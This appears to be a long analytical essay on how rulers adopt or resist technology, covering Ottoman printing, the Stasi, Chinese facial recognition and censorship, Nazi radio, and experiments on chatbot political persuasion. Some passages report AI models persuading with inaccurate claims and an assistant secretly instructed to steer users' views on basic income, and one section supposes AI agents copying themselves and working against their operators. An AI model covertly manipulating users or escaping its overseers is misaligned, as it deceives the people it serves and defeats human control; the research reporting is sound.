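Nobody has found either of the edicts that supposedly banned printing in Turkish, one issued by Bayezid II in 1485 and the other by his son, who renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to a rumour in early modern Europe that nineteenth-century Ottomans and twentieth-century historians later adopted. Schwartz adds that European scholars wanted to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy (passage in Marginal Revolution, *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023).

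Coşgel and colleagues accept that the edicts are doubtful, but they infer a severe restriction from the lack of locally printed Turkish books and from the wording of the 1726 permission, in which the sultan promises to unveil printing like a bride. However, they also mention that a press in Aleppo began printing Christian works in Arabic script in 1706, so printing in that script cannot have been banned everywhere.

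A lack of books may also reflect a lack of readers. Historians generally put Ottoman literacy at 2–3% even around 1800, and the Turkish presses produced only 33 books between 1729 and the end of the century. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, describes Müteferrika's press as an accident in a society that was not ready for it. Sabev (2019) stresses that it was a private venture that the authorities supported but did not start. Many historians now favour weak demand as the explanation, though *Olmayanı Okumamak* (2023) questions it. The licence may have kept sales down by excluding religious books. The state lifted that restriction in 1802 and began printing an official newspaper in 1831. New presses then published 278 books in a decade, but only 22% of them were religious.

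Concern for the jobs of scribes, who copied books by hand, may also have mattered. *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* recounts a seventeenth-century attempt at printing that reportedly failed after religious scholars warned that scribes would suffer hardship, but historians cannot verify the story. The Ottoman state clearly controlled printing, because Müteferrika sought its permission and worked under its rules. There is much weaker evidence that sultans held printing back for centuries to protect their own legitimacy.

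### The sultan who tried to replace his soldiers

Guns strengthened the army that already supported the sultan, but forming a new army threatened it. In 1792 and 1793 Selim III issued military, tax and economic reforms known as the New Order. The Janissaries and other established groups united against him and deposed him in 1807 with a legal opinion from the chief jurisconsult. His cousin Mahmud II, who became sultan the following year, resumed the reforms in 1826, when he was strong enough to defeat the Janissaries.

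This episode suggests that a ruler who tries to replace soldiers with machines risks a revolt. The soldiers would still be armed while he was building the replacement, and they would have a strong reason to act before he finished. Even if they were defending only their own jobs, as the Janissaries were, he would have to keep them content until the machines were ready. He could also introduce the machines slowly, as equipment that made soldiers more effective, so that no single step gave them a reason to revolt.

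### What foreign rivals reward

Japan is the clearest example of a foreign threat weakening an elite's resistance to new technology. Its Tokugawa rulers had severely restricted overseas trade. After an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853, they began to industrialise, and the government that replaced them in 1868 continued to do so. Most people gained little power as a result. The new government strengthened the central state, left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to it, and adopted a constitution on the Prussian model that kept a small group in control.

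Rivalry between states has also made elites invest in their people. Prussia began freeing its serfs in 1807, after Napoleon defeated it, and Russia freed its serfs in 1861, after the Crimean War. Japan made primary schooling compulsory in 1872. All three governments wanted better soldiers and more productive workers. But rivalry also led such governments to adopt guns that saved manpower and, later, missiles that reduced the need for mass armies. Rivalry encourages investment in people only while people are the best source of military and economic strength. If machines became a better source, governments under foreign pressure would move money from schools to chips and power stations, and rulers who wanted to keep investing in their people would find it harder.

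### Why rulers would probably accept AI

In these cases, rulers tended to adopt technologies that added to their force or revenue and to resist those that weakened the people who kept them in power. Researchers chose the cases because the refusals were puzzling, so we can't infer from them how often rulers refuse a technology. The cases do help us identify which features of a technology alarm elites, and advanced AI has few of those features.

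Emperors feared railways and factories because these brought workers together and made the economy depend on them, whereas advanced AI would make the economy depend less on workers. Printing could have undermined the sultan's scholars without replacing them, but AI could do the work of the officials and soldiers it displaced, and perhaps some of the work of persuading the public. A ruler's choice also depends on the size of the gain. Acemoglu and Robinson's basic equations imply that a ruler never refuses a technology that more than doubles output. Even a ruler with no advantage over his rivals survives half the time after adopting it, and half of the larger revenue is more than he would get if he refused the technology and were certain to survive. Only a large income from another source could make refusal worthwhile.

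Acemoglu's lecture adds a reason why even a nervous elite might accept AI. Let $u_C$ be the elite's yearly payoff if it refuses a technology, $u_A$ its payoff if it adopts the technology and stays in power, and $u_B$ its payoff if it adopts the technology and loses power. If $p$ is the chance of losing power and $\delta$ is again the weight on next year, the elite refuses when

$$\delta p(u_A-u_B)>u_A-u_C$$

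so that the expected loss from being replaced is larger than the gain from the technology. Suppose the payoffs are 10 for refusing, 15 for adopting and keeping power, and 5 for adopting and losing it. With $\delta$ at 0.95 and a 60% risk of losing power, the left side is 5.7 and the right side is 5, so the elite refuses. Now suppose it can cut the risk to 30% with surveillance that costs it 1 a year while it holds power. The left side falls to about 2.6 and the right side to 4, so it adopts the technology. Acemoglu notes that elites may add repression and surveillance to a new technology for exactly this purpose. With AI, the technology that creates the risk could also supply the surveillance.

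Governments may still worry that AI will make developers rich and powerful enough to challenge them, much as Russian landowners worried about industrialists. Governments would probably respond by requiring a licence to own or use the strongest systems. That would protect them from rivals, but not the public unless courts or legislatures also controlled how the government used those systems.

### Choosing what AI is for

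An elite that accepts AI can still influence what kind of AI companies build. Acemoglu argues that developers can design AI mainly to replace workers or mainly to make them more productive, and that their choice depends on taxes, subsidies, workers' bargaining power and the beliefs of the people who run technology companies. Firms sometimes automate work that people would do more productively, because automation moves income from workers to owners. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attribute 50 to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980 to automation's uneven effects across groups of workers.

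If this is right, the feedback loop that Bell and Korinek describe also works through the design of technology, because workers weakened by one machine have less say in how the next is designed. This process is not inevitable. By 1900 a few corporations dominated American industry and were gaining political power, but reformers then won antitrust laws, a federal income tax and more room for unions to bargain. They did so when corporations still needed workers and politicians still needed votes.

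The lecture provides a framework and historical examples more than it tests whether governments can steer AI. Much of its warning is also about AI that replaces people before it can do their work well. Steering is harder when AI does the work better than people. A government can subsidise software that helps doctors, for example, but if the same system can soon treat patients alone, keeping doctors involved means continuing to forbid a cheaper and perhaps safer service. The government would also have to persuade voters to accept the ban while rival countries allowed the service. Agreements between rivals could ease that pressure, but each country would be tempted to cheat, especially in military uses.

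## Surveillance in practice, from the Stasi to facial recognition

Surveillance may persuade a nervous elite to accept a new technology, but for a long time it also made rulers depend on many people. A secret police force needs staff who will spy on their own society and informers whom other people still trust. AI could do much of this work. Most of the evidence on whether it already does comes from China, and the strongest evidence concerns facial recognition rather than newer systems that can read and write.

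### Watching a population by hand

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, ran one of the densest surveillance networks in history. According to the BStU, the agency that kept its files after German reunification, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in 1988. In a country of about 16 million, that was about one employee or informer for every 60 inhabitants, a ratio that would require nearly six million people in the United States today.

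Stasi informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. The Stasi chose them and generally turned volunteers away. It could have people arrested based on informers' reports, but it preferred quieter methods, such as keeping a student out of university, blocking a promotion or spreading a damaging rumour. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) describes research that found that informers were motivated mainly by political belief.

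The East German state could watch almost everyone, but it still had to keep a large surveillance staff loyal. Full-time employees had above-average pay and many privileges, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The Official Employees of the MfS* (the ministry's German abbreviation). From 1968 the ministry added more than 3,200 employees a year, many of them children of existing staff, and it largely escaped normal budget limits.

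The spying also did lasting damage, which *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measured by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. The central government decided almost everything about how the districts were run, but each district's Stasi office chose its own methods, so people on the two sides lived under the same laws with different numbers of informers around them. On average, 3.8 people per 1,000 were informers of the main type, and counties typically differed by 1.4 per 1,000.

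A difference of that size was associated with less trust in strangers and less interest in politics after reunification, as well as €84 a month less in income and 1.4 percentage points more time in unemployment. Zealous Stasi offices may have harmed their districts in other ways too, but other district authorities had so little power that spying is the most likely cause. A ruler who relies on a productive economy therefore loses growth by using informers, in addition to the money spent on their wages.

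The regime still fell, even though the Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition. Its files were of little use once nobody was willing to shoot protesters. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and armed police and soldiers let them pass. The Soviet Union, which had crushed an East German uprising with tanks in 1953, kept its troops in barracks. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, and citizens soon occupied the Stasi's offices and secured its files.

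### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI helps a government keep control. It uses a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. It also identifies 28,023 contracts between police or other security agencies and facial-recognition companies, out of almost three million government purchase contracts. One 2018 contract required a city police department's system to cover at least 30 million people.

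Beraja and colleagues first tested whether unrest led police to buy facial recognition technology. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But a fast-changing city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so they also used weather data to help isolate the effect of unrest.

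Beraja and colleagues used 18 measures of local weather, together with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, to predict unrest in each prefecture. Local weather alone is a poor predictor because on many days nobody is planning a protest anywhere, but when people are protesting elsewhere, a thunderstorm can help determine whether a particular city joins in. The weather was unrelated to how much a police department wanted technology. Unrest predicted this way raised police purchases of technology by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

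The next step was to find out whether the technology worked. A simple comparison would mislead, since police buy most where unrest is worst. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that favours unrest led to less of it where police had already bought a lot of facial recognition. They estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in such weather raises unrest by

$$0.92-0.23A$$

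standard deviations, where $A$ is how far the prefecture's stock of police AI is above average, also in standard deviations. With an average stock the effect is 0.92. With a stock one standard deviation higher it is 0.69, or a quarter less. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, a similar increase in the combined stock cut the effect by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did facial recognition that hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies had bought. If the real cause had been richer or better-run cities, those purchases should have mattered too.

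In two of the four versions of the main test, the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The technology also seems to reduce flare-ups of unrest without making a place peaceful. In average weather, a larger combined stock of AI and cameras was associated with slightly more unrest, probably because police had bought the equipment where they expected trouble. News reports can't show whether people had fewer grievances or were only more afraid. Beraja and colleagues themselves say that China's stability does not depend mainly on AI.

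Facial recognition's effect on the police matters just as much in determining how much a ruler depends on people. A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The software was apparently replacing some patrols, although people still had to interpret its results.

The companies also gained. Within two years of its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many were for shops and other private customers. Government contracts bring money and access to large collections of face images, which companies can use to improve products for all their customers. Beraja and colleagues use the word "AI-tocracy" for the resulting loop, in which repression pays for innovation that makes repression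 more effective. The loop gives rulers a reassurance about new technology that the elites who feared railways lacked.

All this evidence is about technology from before 2021. More recently, *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that digital surveillance makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday matters, but that the effect weakens as people get used to it and learn how rarely the state punishes them. If this is right, a government can't rely on cameras alone but must also keep punishing people, which for now takes police officers.

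### Surveillance in place of welfare

Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that surveillance removes the need a ruler may otherwise have to keep the whole population fairly content. Committed opponents are expensive to win over, but they need more moderate people to organise a large protest. A government that can't identify the committed opponents spends money on welfare and public services to keep the moderates at home. Once it can identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than this spending.

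Xu used China's Golden Shield Project to test this choice between repression and concession. Its first phase, completed in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone blacklisted for petitioning the government booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

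About 40 prefectures finished the first phase early, and Xu compared their counties with the rest. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 4 to 12% more in the early counties, depending on the method. Xu also analysed several budgets together and found that security spending rose by about 29 million yuan more per county in the early group. Welfare spending and support for farming still rose there, but by 31 million and 10 million yuan less per county than in the rest. Education spending showed no clear change, perhaps because local governments still wanted educated workers.

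The second phase of camera installation was associated with more arrests. Pilot counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, when the average was only 0.13. The result holds even when Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression was heaviest, are excluded. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. The police may have already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or people may have learned to avoid the cameras.

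One weakness of the first-phase comparison is that the early prefectures were those the Ministry of Public Security had praised for excellent work, and energetic police might have won larger budgets anyway. Pilot counties also produced 12% less cotton and 11% less oil crops than expected. Xu mentions farming to show that more efficient government can't explain the fall in public services, since city cameras would not help officials manage farms. But it is also hard to see why city cameras would reduce the cotton crop, so the pilot counties may have differed from the others in ways the study missed.

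The theory also applies to simple technology. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and distributed them to officials through a simple computer program. Xu cites research showing that the people on the list subsequently earned 5% less and were less likely to have a job. The list allowed the government to punish its opponents without making everyone else poorer.

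### Selling the technology abroad

A government without its own AI industry can import these methods. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals among 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies. A company was three times as likely to start exporting after it won a security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest. Local protests in China may have helped improve the systems that police in other countries buy.

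Companies outside China also sell surveillance technology. The records that Beraja and colleagues used include a Huawei "safe city" project in Laos, German security equipment for a bridge in southern China, and Israeli software for Brazil's federal police. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes leaked documents about Chinese systems for monitoring and censoring internet traffic in other countries. The software flags suspicious users and patterns, and human analysts decide how to respond.

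This evidence shows who sold what, but not whether the buyers had fewer protests afterwards. Imported surveillance might also make a ruler less dependent on his citizens but more dependent on the Chinese government. If he can't maintain or inspect the system, he has to trust a foreign company, and perhaps its government, with information about his own officials as well as his opponents.

### Software that reads

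Police can use facial recognition to identify who went to a protest, and language models to read what people wrote to one another beforehand. Page (2026) points out in *AI and democracy* that such models could remove the Stasi's main limitation, its cost, because a state could assign an AI agent to every citizen. The agent could read messages, listen to conversations, look for early signs of disloyalty and either warn the person or alert the police. It could also monitor what people tell their AI assistants, which may be more than they would tell a neighbour.

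Some of this is already happening in China, though the public evidence is mostly descriptive. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law reports that a user of WeChat, the country's main messaging app, then sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message stayed on the sender's computer but disappeared from their phone and never reached the colleague. The incident shows how far censorship reaches into private conversation. It does not show how much language models have added, because older software could have blocked a word in the same way.

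According to Law, Chinese platforms use AI for the first check and leave unclear cases to human censors. People are probably still needed because AI alone would flag too many innocent people. Suppose that 1,600 of 16 million citizens are secretly organising against the government, and that a system classifies 99% of people correctly. It will find almost all the organisers but also flag about 160,000 innocent people, roughly 100 for every organiser. A second AI check could remove many of these errors, unless both systems tend to make the same mistakes.

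Xu's theory suggests that punishing everyone on the list could backfire, because people who expect punishment whatever they do have less reason to stay out of a protest. Selective repression needs accurate information, and for now a person has to check it.

### Uses in democracies

Democratic governments buy similar systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six of these systems, from their original plans to everyday use.

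| System | Country | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Recording number plates |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Comparing faces in the street with a police watchlist |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Selecting welfare applications for investigation |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying suspected militants in Gaza |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Flagging people in Xinjiang as suspicious |
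| Sfera | Russia | Recognising faces in the Moscow metro |

Sania and colleagues found the same weaknesses in the systems of democracies and autocracies, although they had expected sharp differences. Police reused data that other parts of government had collected for different purposes. Staff did not always follow rules that required a person to check the results. Some systems recorded traits that identified members of vulnerable groups. Central systems under military or security control often escaped formal oversight. Where many agencies and companies shared a system, it was hard to say who was responsible.

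The comparison shows that a democracy can build tools that a less scrupulous government could later use against its critics. It can't show how common such misuse is, because Sania and colleagues chose systems that already met a definition of AI that enables authoritarian practices. It also doesn't measure any effect on protests or elections.

Institutions have sometimes forced governments to reduce surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, public anger led Congress to restrict the government's collection of phone records in 2015. Voters, courts and journalists could force this change because they knew about the programme. Some AI developers also limit how governments may use their models for surveillance, but a government can look for another supplier.

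### What frightened people hide

People under surveillance who fear punishment hide their opinions, so the ruler learns less about them, and more computing power may not fix this. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) applies this old difficulty to AI, which learns from data. As Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) puts it, Chinese data reflect what citizens are willing to say in public after decades of censorship, which may be far from what they believe.

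The political scientist Eddie Yang tested the idea with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. According to his summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI became less accurate at censoring as earlier censorship and repression increased. Its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people started to say what they really thought. The software would therefore fail when the ruler most needed it. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem.

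During China's protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which censors' lists of banned words could not cover. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, takes hope from such inventions. He advises Chinese people to write plainly on Western platforms so that the government can't collect their puns and code words to train its software.

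One reply is that censors can get the data from elsewhere. Yang himself found that material from the free world improves an AI system's ability to censor. Law answers that foreign data help only partly, because slang on Weibo, a Chinese social network, differs so much from political talk on Western platforms. This answer is probably weaker for modern language models. Yang's results date from 2023 or earlier, and a modern model has been trained on enough text about politics, irony and wordplay to recognise many jokes that no censor has labelled for it. It would still have difficulty interpreting a symbol whose meaning protesters had agreed on only hours before.

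Xu instead argues that if the police make arrests quietly, most people don't realise how closely the state is watching and go on speaking freely. The government can publicise a few cases to frighten people and hide the rest. Much useful information also doesn't depend on people being honest. For example, the location of a person's phone can reveal regular visits to a known dissident, even if that person praises the government every day.

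A ruler may not even need to know what people believe if people don't know what others believe, as in Ova's argument about separate news feeds. In East Germany, fear of informers kept people from finding out by limiting independent discussion to very small groups. Such silence can last for decades and then break suddenly, because the ruler is as surprised as everyone else to learn how many people are angry. The information problem is therefore a good reason to expect sudden crises under surveillance, but a weaker reason to expect the public to have much influence between them.

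### Machines that feel no loyalty

Rulers might also hesitate to depend on systems they can't fully control. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people by threatening them and inspiring loyalty to a party or nation. An AI agent doesn't fear prison or feel patriotism. It can also copy itself or move across borders, and a foreign government might hack it. Veitch concludes that a regime would have no way to punish an agent that worked against it.

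Rulers use punishment and loyalty to make people do what they want, but a ruler needs neither to control an AI system that engineers can test, correct and shut down. Human watchers are also less dependable. Xu notes that a large secret police force can itself threaten a dictator, and that digital surveillance may reduce his reliance on the army and so the risk of a military coup.

Veitch's argument is therefore strongest if engineers can't reliably control advanced AI. Present methods of control are imperfect, so a cautious ruler might keep people in charge of the most sensitive work, such as watching the generals. He would still need those people's loyalty, but he would need far fewer people than the Stasi did.

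### Prosperity and redundant citizens

Veitch also argues that AI could weaken public support for authoritarian governments. Many of these governments have no real elections to justify their rule, so they rely on economic growth. Political theorists call this performance legitimacy. AI could increase growth by reducing the need for human labour, but many people who had accepted the government's rule in return for rising living standards could lose their jobs. The government could blame scapegoats, but that would not bring the jobs back.

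Large-scale surveillance is also still expensive. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan (about $199 billion) on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. He thinks an economic slowdown would make this spending harder to afford, and that it is unclear whether AI has reduced the total.

The sum was about 1.3% of China's GDP, a smaller burden than the comparison with the army suggests, and it probably included a lot of ordinary policing. If that figure is even roughly right, the spending is far below the cost at which owners in *Automation and Repression* would accept permanent redistribution, and cost alone is unlikely to stop a government that has decided to repress.

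A government could also use the wealth from AI to replace lost wages with payments. It would then keep its performance legitimacy, since people would still be getting richer under its rule. But Xu's results suggest that payments might grow more slowly as surveillance improved.

The order in which AI replaces different workers may matter most. Software could replace office workers well before robots can replace police officers. For some years, a ruler might then face millions of people who had lost their livelihoods while still relying on officers with unemployed close relatives. He would know more about protesters than the Stasi ever did, but he would still need officers to stop them.

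## Propaganda and AI persuasion

A ruler who still needs officers to hold back a crowd, or voters to keep him in office, may find it easier to persuade them than to threaten them. If AI let him persuade people with little effort, he could manufacture much of the consent he still needed. Earlier governments had slower tools for shaping opinion. The Ottoman state licensed printing to control what people read, and twentieth-century governments could use radio to speak directly to millions of people.

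### German radio before and after January 1933

German radio carried almost no politics until 1929. The Weimar government then began broadcasting pro-government material and kept the Nazis off the air almost completely. In the second half of 1932 it put the regional stations under the Interior Ministry, so Hitler took over a centralised network when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. In the five weeks before the March election, Nazi officials spoke on the radio 28 times, compared with four times in the previous ten years.

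*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares voting across more than 900 districts with stronger and weaker radio signals. It estimates that radio reduced the Nazi vote in September 1930, when the party won 18.2% but would have won 22.3% without radio, and increased it in March 1933, when the party won 43.9% but would have won about 41%. By this estimate, five weeks of Nazi broadcasts account for roughly a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932.

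Engineers had placed the transmitters near big cities, where people voted differently anyway. Adena and colleagues therefore adjusted for population, occupations, religion and earlier votes. They also found that signal strength had no effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical.

The government's broadcasts in 1930 persuaded a larger share of their audience than the Nazis' did in 1933. Assuming four voters listened to each registered set, about 37% of listeners followed the advice not to vote for extremists, and about 10% followed the advice to vote Nazi. The Nazi campaign was shorter and was aimed at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. Talking people out of supporting a party is also generally easier than talking them into it. Adena and colleagues cite a figure of 65% for a Russian television channel that urged viewers in 1999 not to vote for the government's party.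 A ruler who only has to discredit his opponents may therefore need less persuasive power than one who has to win support for himself.

After 1933, votes no longer showed what Germans thought, but the regime still wanted people to report on their neighbours. Adena and colleagues counted antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews before 1942. Many of those deportations began with a denunciation. Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, there were 22% more letters and 21% more deportations. The broadcasts produced cooperation that surveillance software might now replace.

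The propaganda's effect was roughly three times the average in cities that had attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death. But it backfired in cities that had a Jewish community at that time and no pogrom, where a stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. It may seem doubtful that attitudes could last six centuries, but votes for the far right in 1924 also predicted where the broadcasts worked best. Adena and colleagues conclude that the broadcasts changed some people's beliefs, because merely reassuring antisemites that nobody would punish them should not have reduced hostility anywhere. Listeners who knew that the claims about their neighbours were false may have begun to doubt the regime on other subjects.

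### Free access to foreign news in Beijing

A government can also influence opinion by withholding information. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people gain a way around censorship. From 2015 to 2017, they followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing, 331 of whom already used software to reach blocked foreign websites. They randomly assigned the other 1,476 to groups and gave some groups fast, reliable software for this purpose, free for 18 months.

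Nearly half of the students who received a tool for bypassing internet censorship in China never used it. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that fewer than 5% used the tool to read foreign news unless they received extra encouragement.

The encouragement lasted four months, first through newsletters about foreign news sites and then through quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find the answers on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. Average time on that site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and students kept reading after the payments stopped. At the end of the experiment, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep the software.

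Fear doesn't seem to explain why so few students read foreign news at first. Chen and Yang told students that the service logged their activity, yet 77% of the men and 62% of the women used it at least once to visit pornographic sites. When asked directly before the experiment, 68.9% of students said they distrusted the central government. An indirect method that hid individual answers gave almost the same figure, 69.7%. Many students evidently distrusted the government but didn't think foreign news was worth the effort.

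Those who did start reading came to trust the government 21.3% less than students without this exposure. They were also 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest. They told their roommates some of what they had learned, but Chen and Yang calculate that too little would spread this way to inform the whole student population, even if many more students had free access.

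Censorship can therefore work even when people could get around it, as long as most of them don't look for a way. An official chatbot could work the same way. If it answered nearly every question well and avoided a few subjects, most users would have little reason to try another.

### Persuasion in a paid conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments so far on persuasion by chatbots. In these experiments, 19 language models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each model argued for a set position, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale.

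Conversations with a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5 points and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. Talking to a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to concentrate on information, the average effect was 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to concentrate on information. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A state that wanted to persuade people would have little reason to correct the inaccuracies,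 at least until people noticed them.

Giving models a participant's earlier opinions, and in some tests their age, gender and party, made them surprisingly little more persuasive, with an average gain of less than half a point. This is mildly reassuring about governments that hold large files on their citizens, though a nine-minute chat with a stranger can't show what a chatbot might do with years of someone's private conversations.

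A ruler would also find it hard to monopolise the ability to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. Using it raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly equal to that of the much larger GPT-4o from August 2024. An opposition group could use the same method if the government let people talk to the group's chatbot.

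A ruler or an opposition wants to change what people do as well as what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The increase came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition. Giving participants more facts was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, though it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 points.

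So a government might use AI to turn passive supporters into active ones, for example by getting them to vote or attend a rally. But signing a petition in Britain takes a minute and carries no risk, so we can infer little from the petition results about whether a chatbot could get someone to inform on a friend or defy the police.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They consider the survey experiments, including Hause Lin and colleagues' 2025 *Nature* paper on persuading voters, good evidence that chatbots can persuade people once a conversation about politics begins. They wanted to know how often that happens.

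Researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features. 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

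| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change could easily have been due to chance. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The estimated effect was small even among people who did receive the hidden arguments, at 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark during a conversation about household bills is apparently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

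Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to push harder to have much effect, which would make users and outside auditors more likely to catch it. Companies also have limited opportunities to influence voters this way, since only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

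### When the state controls the chatbot

The effect on a population is roughly the share of people who have a persuasive conversation multiplied by the average change in their opinions. If a conversation moves people 10 points and one person in 50 has it, average opinion moves by 0.2 points. The survey experiments measure the average change, and Velez and colleagues show that the share of people who have such conversations in ordinary use is small.

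A state could raise that number in ways a company can't. It could put its assistant in every school and make people use it to claim benefits or file taxes. It could block competing assistants so that annoyed users couldn't switch. It could also repeat the message for years, which might matter because more than half of GPT-4o's effect disappeared within a month. Velez and colleagues saw no sign that the effect grew over eight weeks, but their participants encountered the topic too rarely to test constant repetition well.

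People in these studies had agreed to take part, could stop, and went back afterwards to friends and news sources that might contradict the chatbot. Researchers also told participants in the petition experiments what the study had been about. A government would not have to allow or do any of this. But people who have lived under a dictatorship may discount anything that comes from the state, while the volunteers had no particular reason to distrust a university's chatbot.

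The German results are therefore a useful check on the chatbot figures, because the German government controlled the radio. Its broadcasts changed the vote by a few points, which was enough to matter in a close contest but far too little to let a government choose what the public believed. However, radio couldn't answer objections, and most German households didn't yet own a set.

### Why an elite might want a divided public

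Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, asks what elites would want the public to believe if AI did make public opinion easy to move. In his model, an elite needs majority support for one of two policies, but it doesn't know which it will want next year. It gains $H$ whenever it gets the policy it wants. Moving the share of the public that supports the first policy from $p$ to $p'$ costs $c(p'-p)$, and large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones.

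A public that agrees strongly is awkward for such an elite. It may be useful today, but it will be expensive to turn around if the elite changes its mind. Kunievsky shows that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split:

$$\left|p'-\tfrac12\right|\le\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

For example, suppose 60% of people support what the elite wants now, and there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next year. If the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the change in public support, and the elite cares equally about both years, the elite will pay to reduce its own majority to about 57%. Cheaper persuasion makes this kind of intervention worthwhile at a wider range of initial levels of support.

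The result changes when two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. An evenly divided public is then dangerous for the elite in power, because the next government can win it over at little cost. The elite in power may prefer to build a majority so large that overturning it would cost its rival more than the rival would gain. A rival will move opinion by at most the distance $\Delta$ at which the cost equals the gain, so $c(\Delta)=H$. With $H=1$ and a cost of $k$ times the square of the change, this distance is $1/\sqrt{k}$.

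| Cost of persuasion, $k$ | Furthest a rival will move opinion | Support needed to deter the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 points | 70% |
| 6.25 | 40 points | 90% |
| Below 4 | More than 50 points | No majority is large enough |

Moderately cheap persuasion can therefore push competing elites to build broad public agreement, provided they can afford it. When persuasion is very cheap, however, both elites in Kunievsky's simulations return to keeping the public evenly split. Competition between parties would thus be a less reliable safeguard if AI made persuasion almost free.

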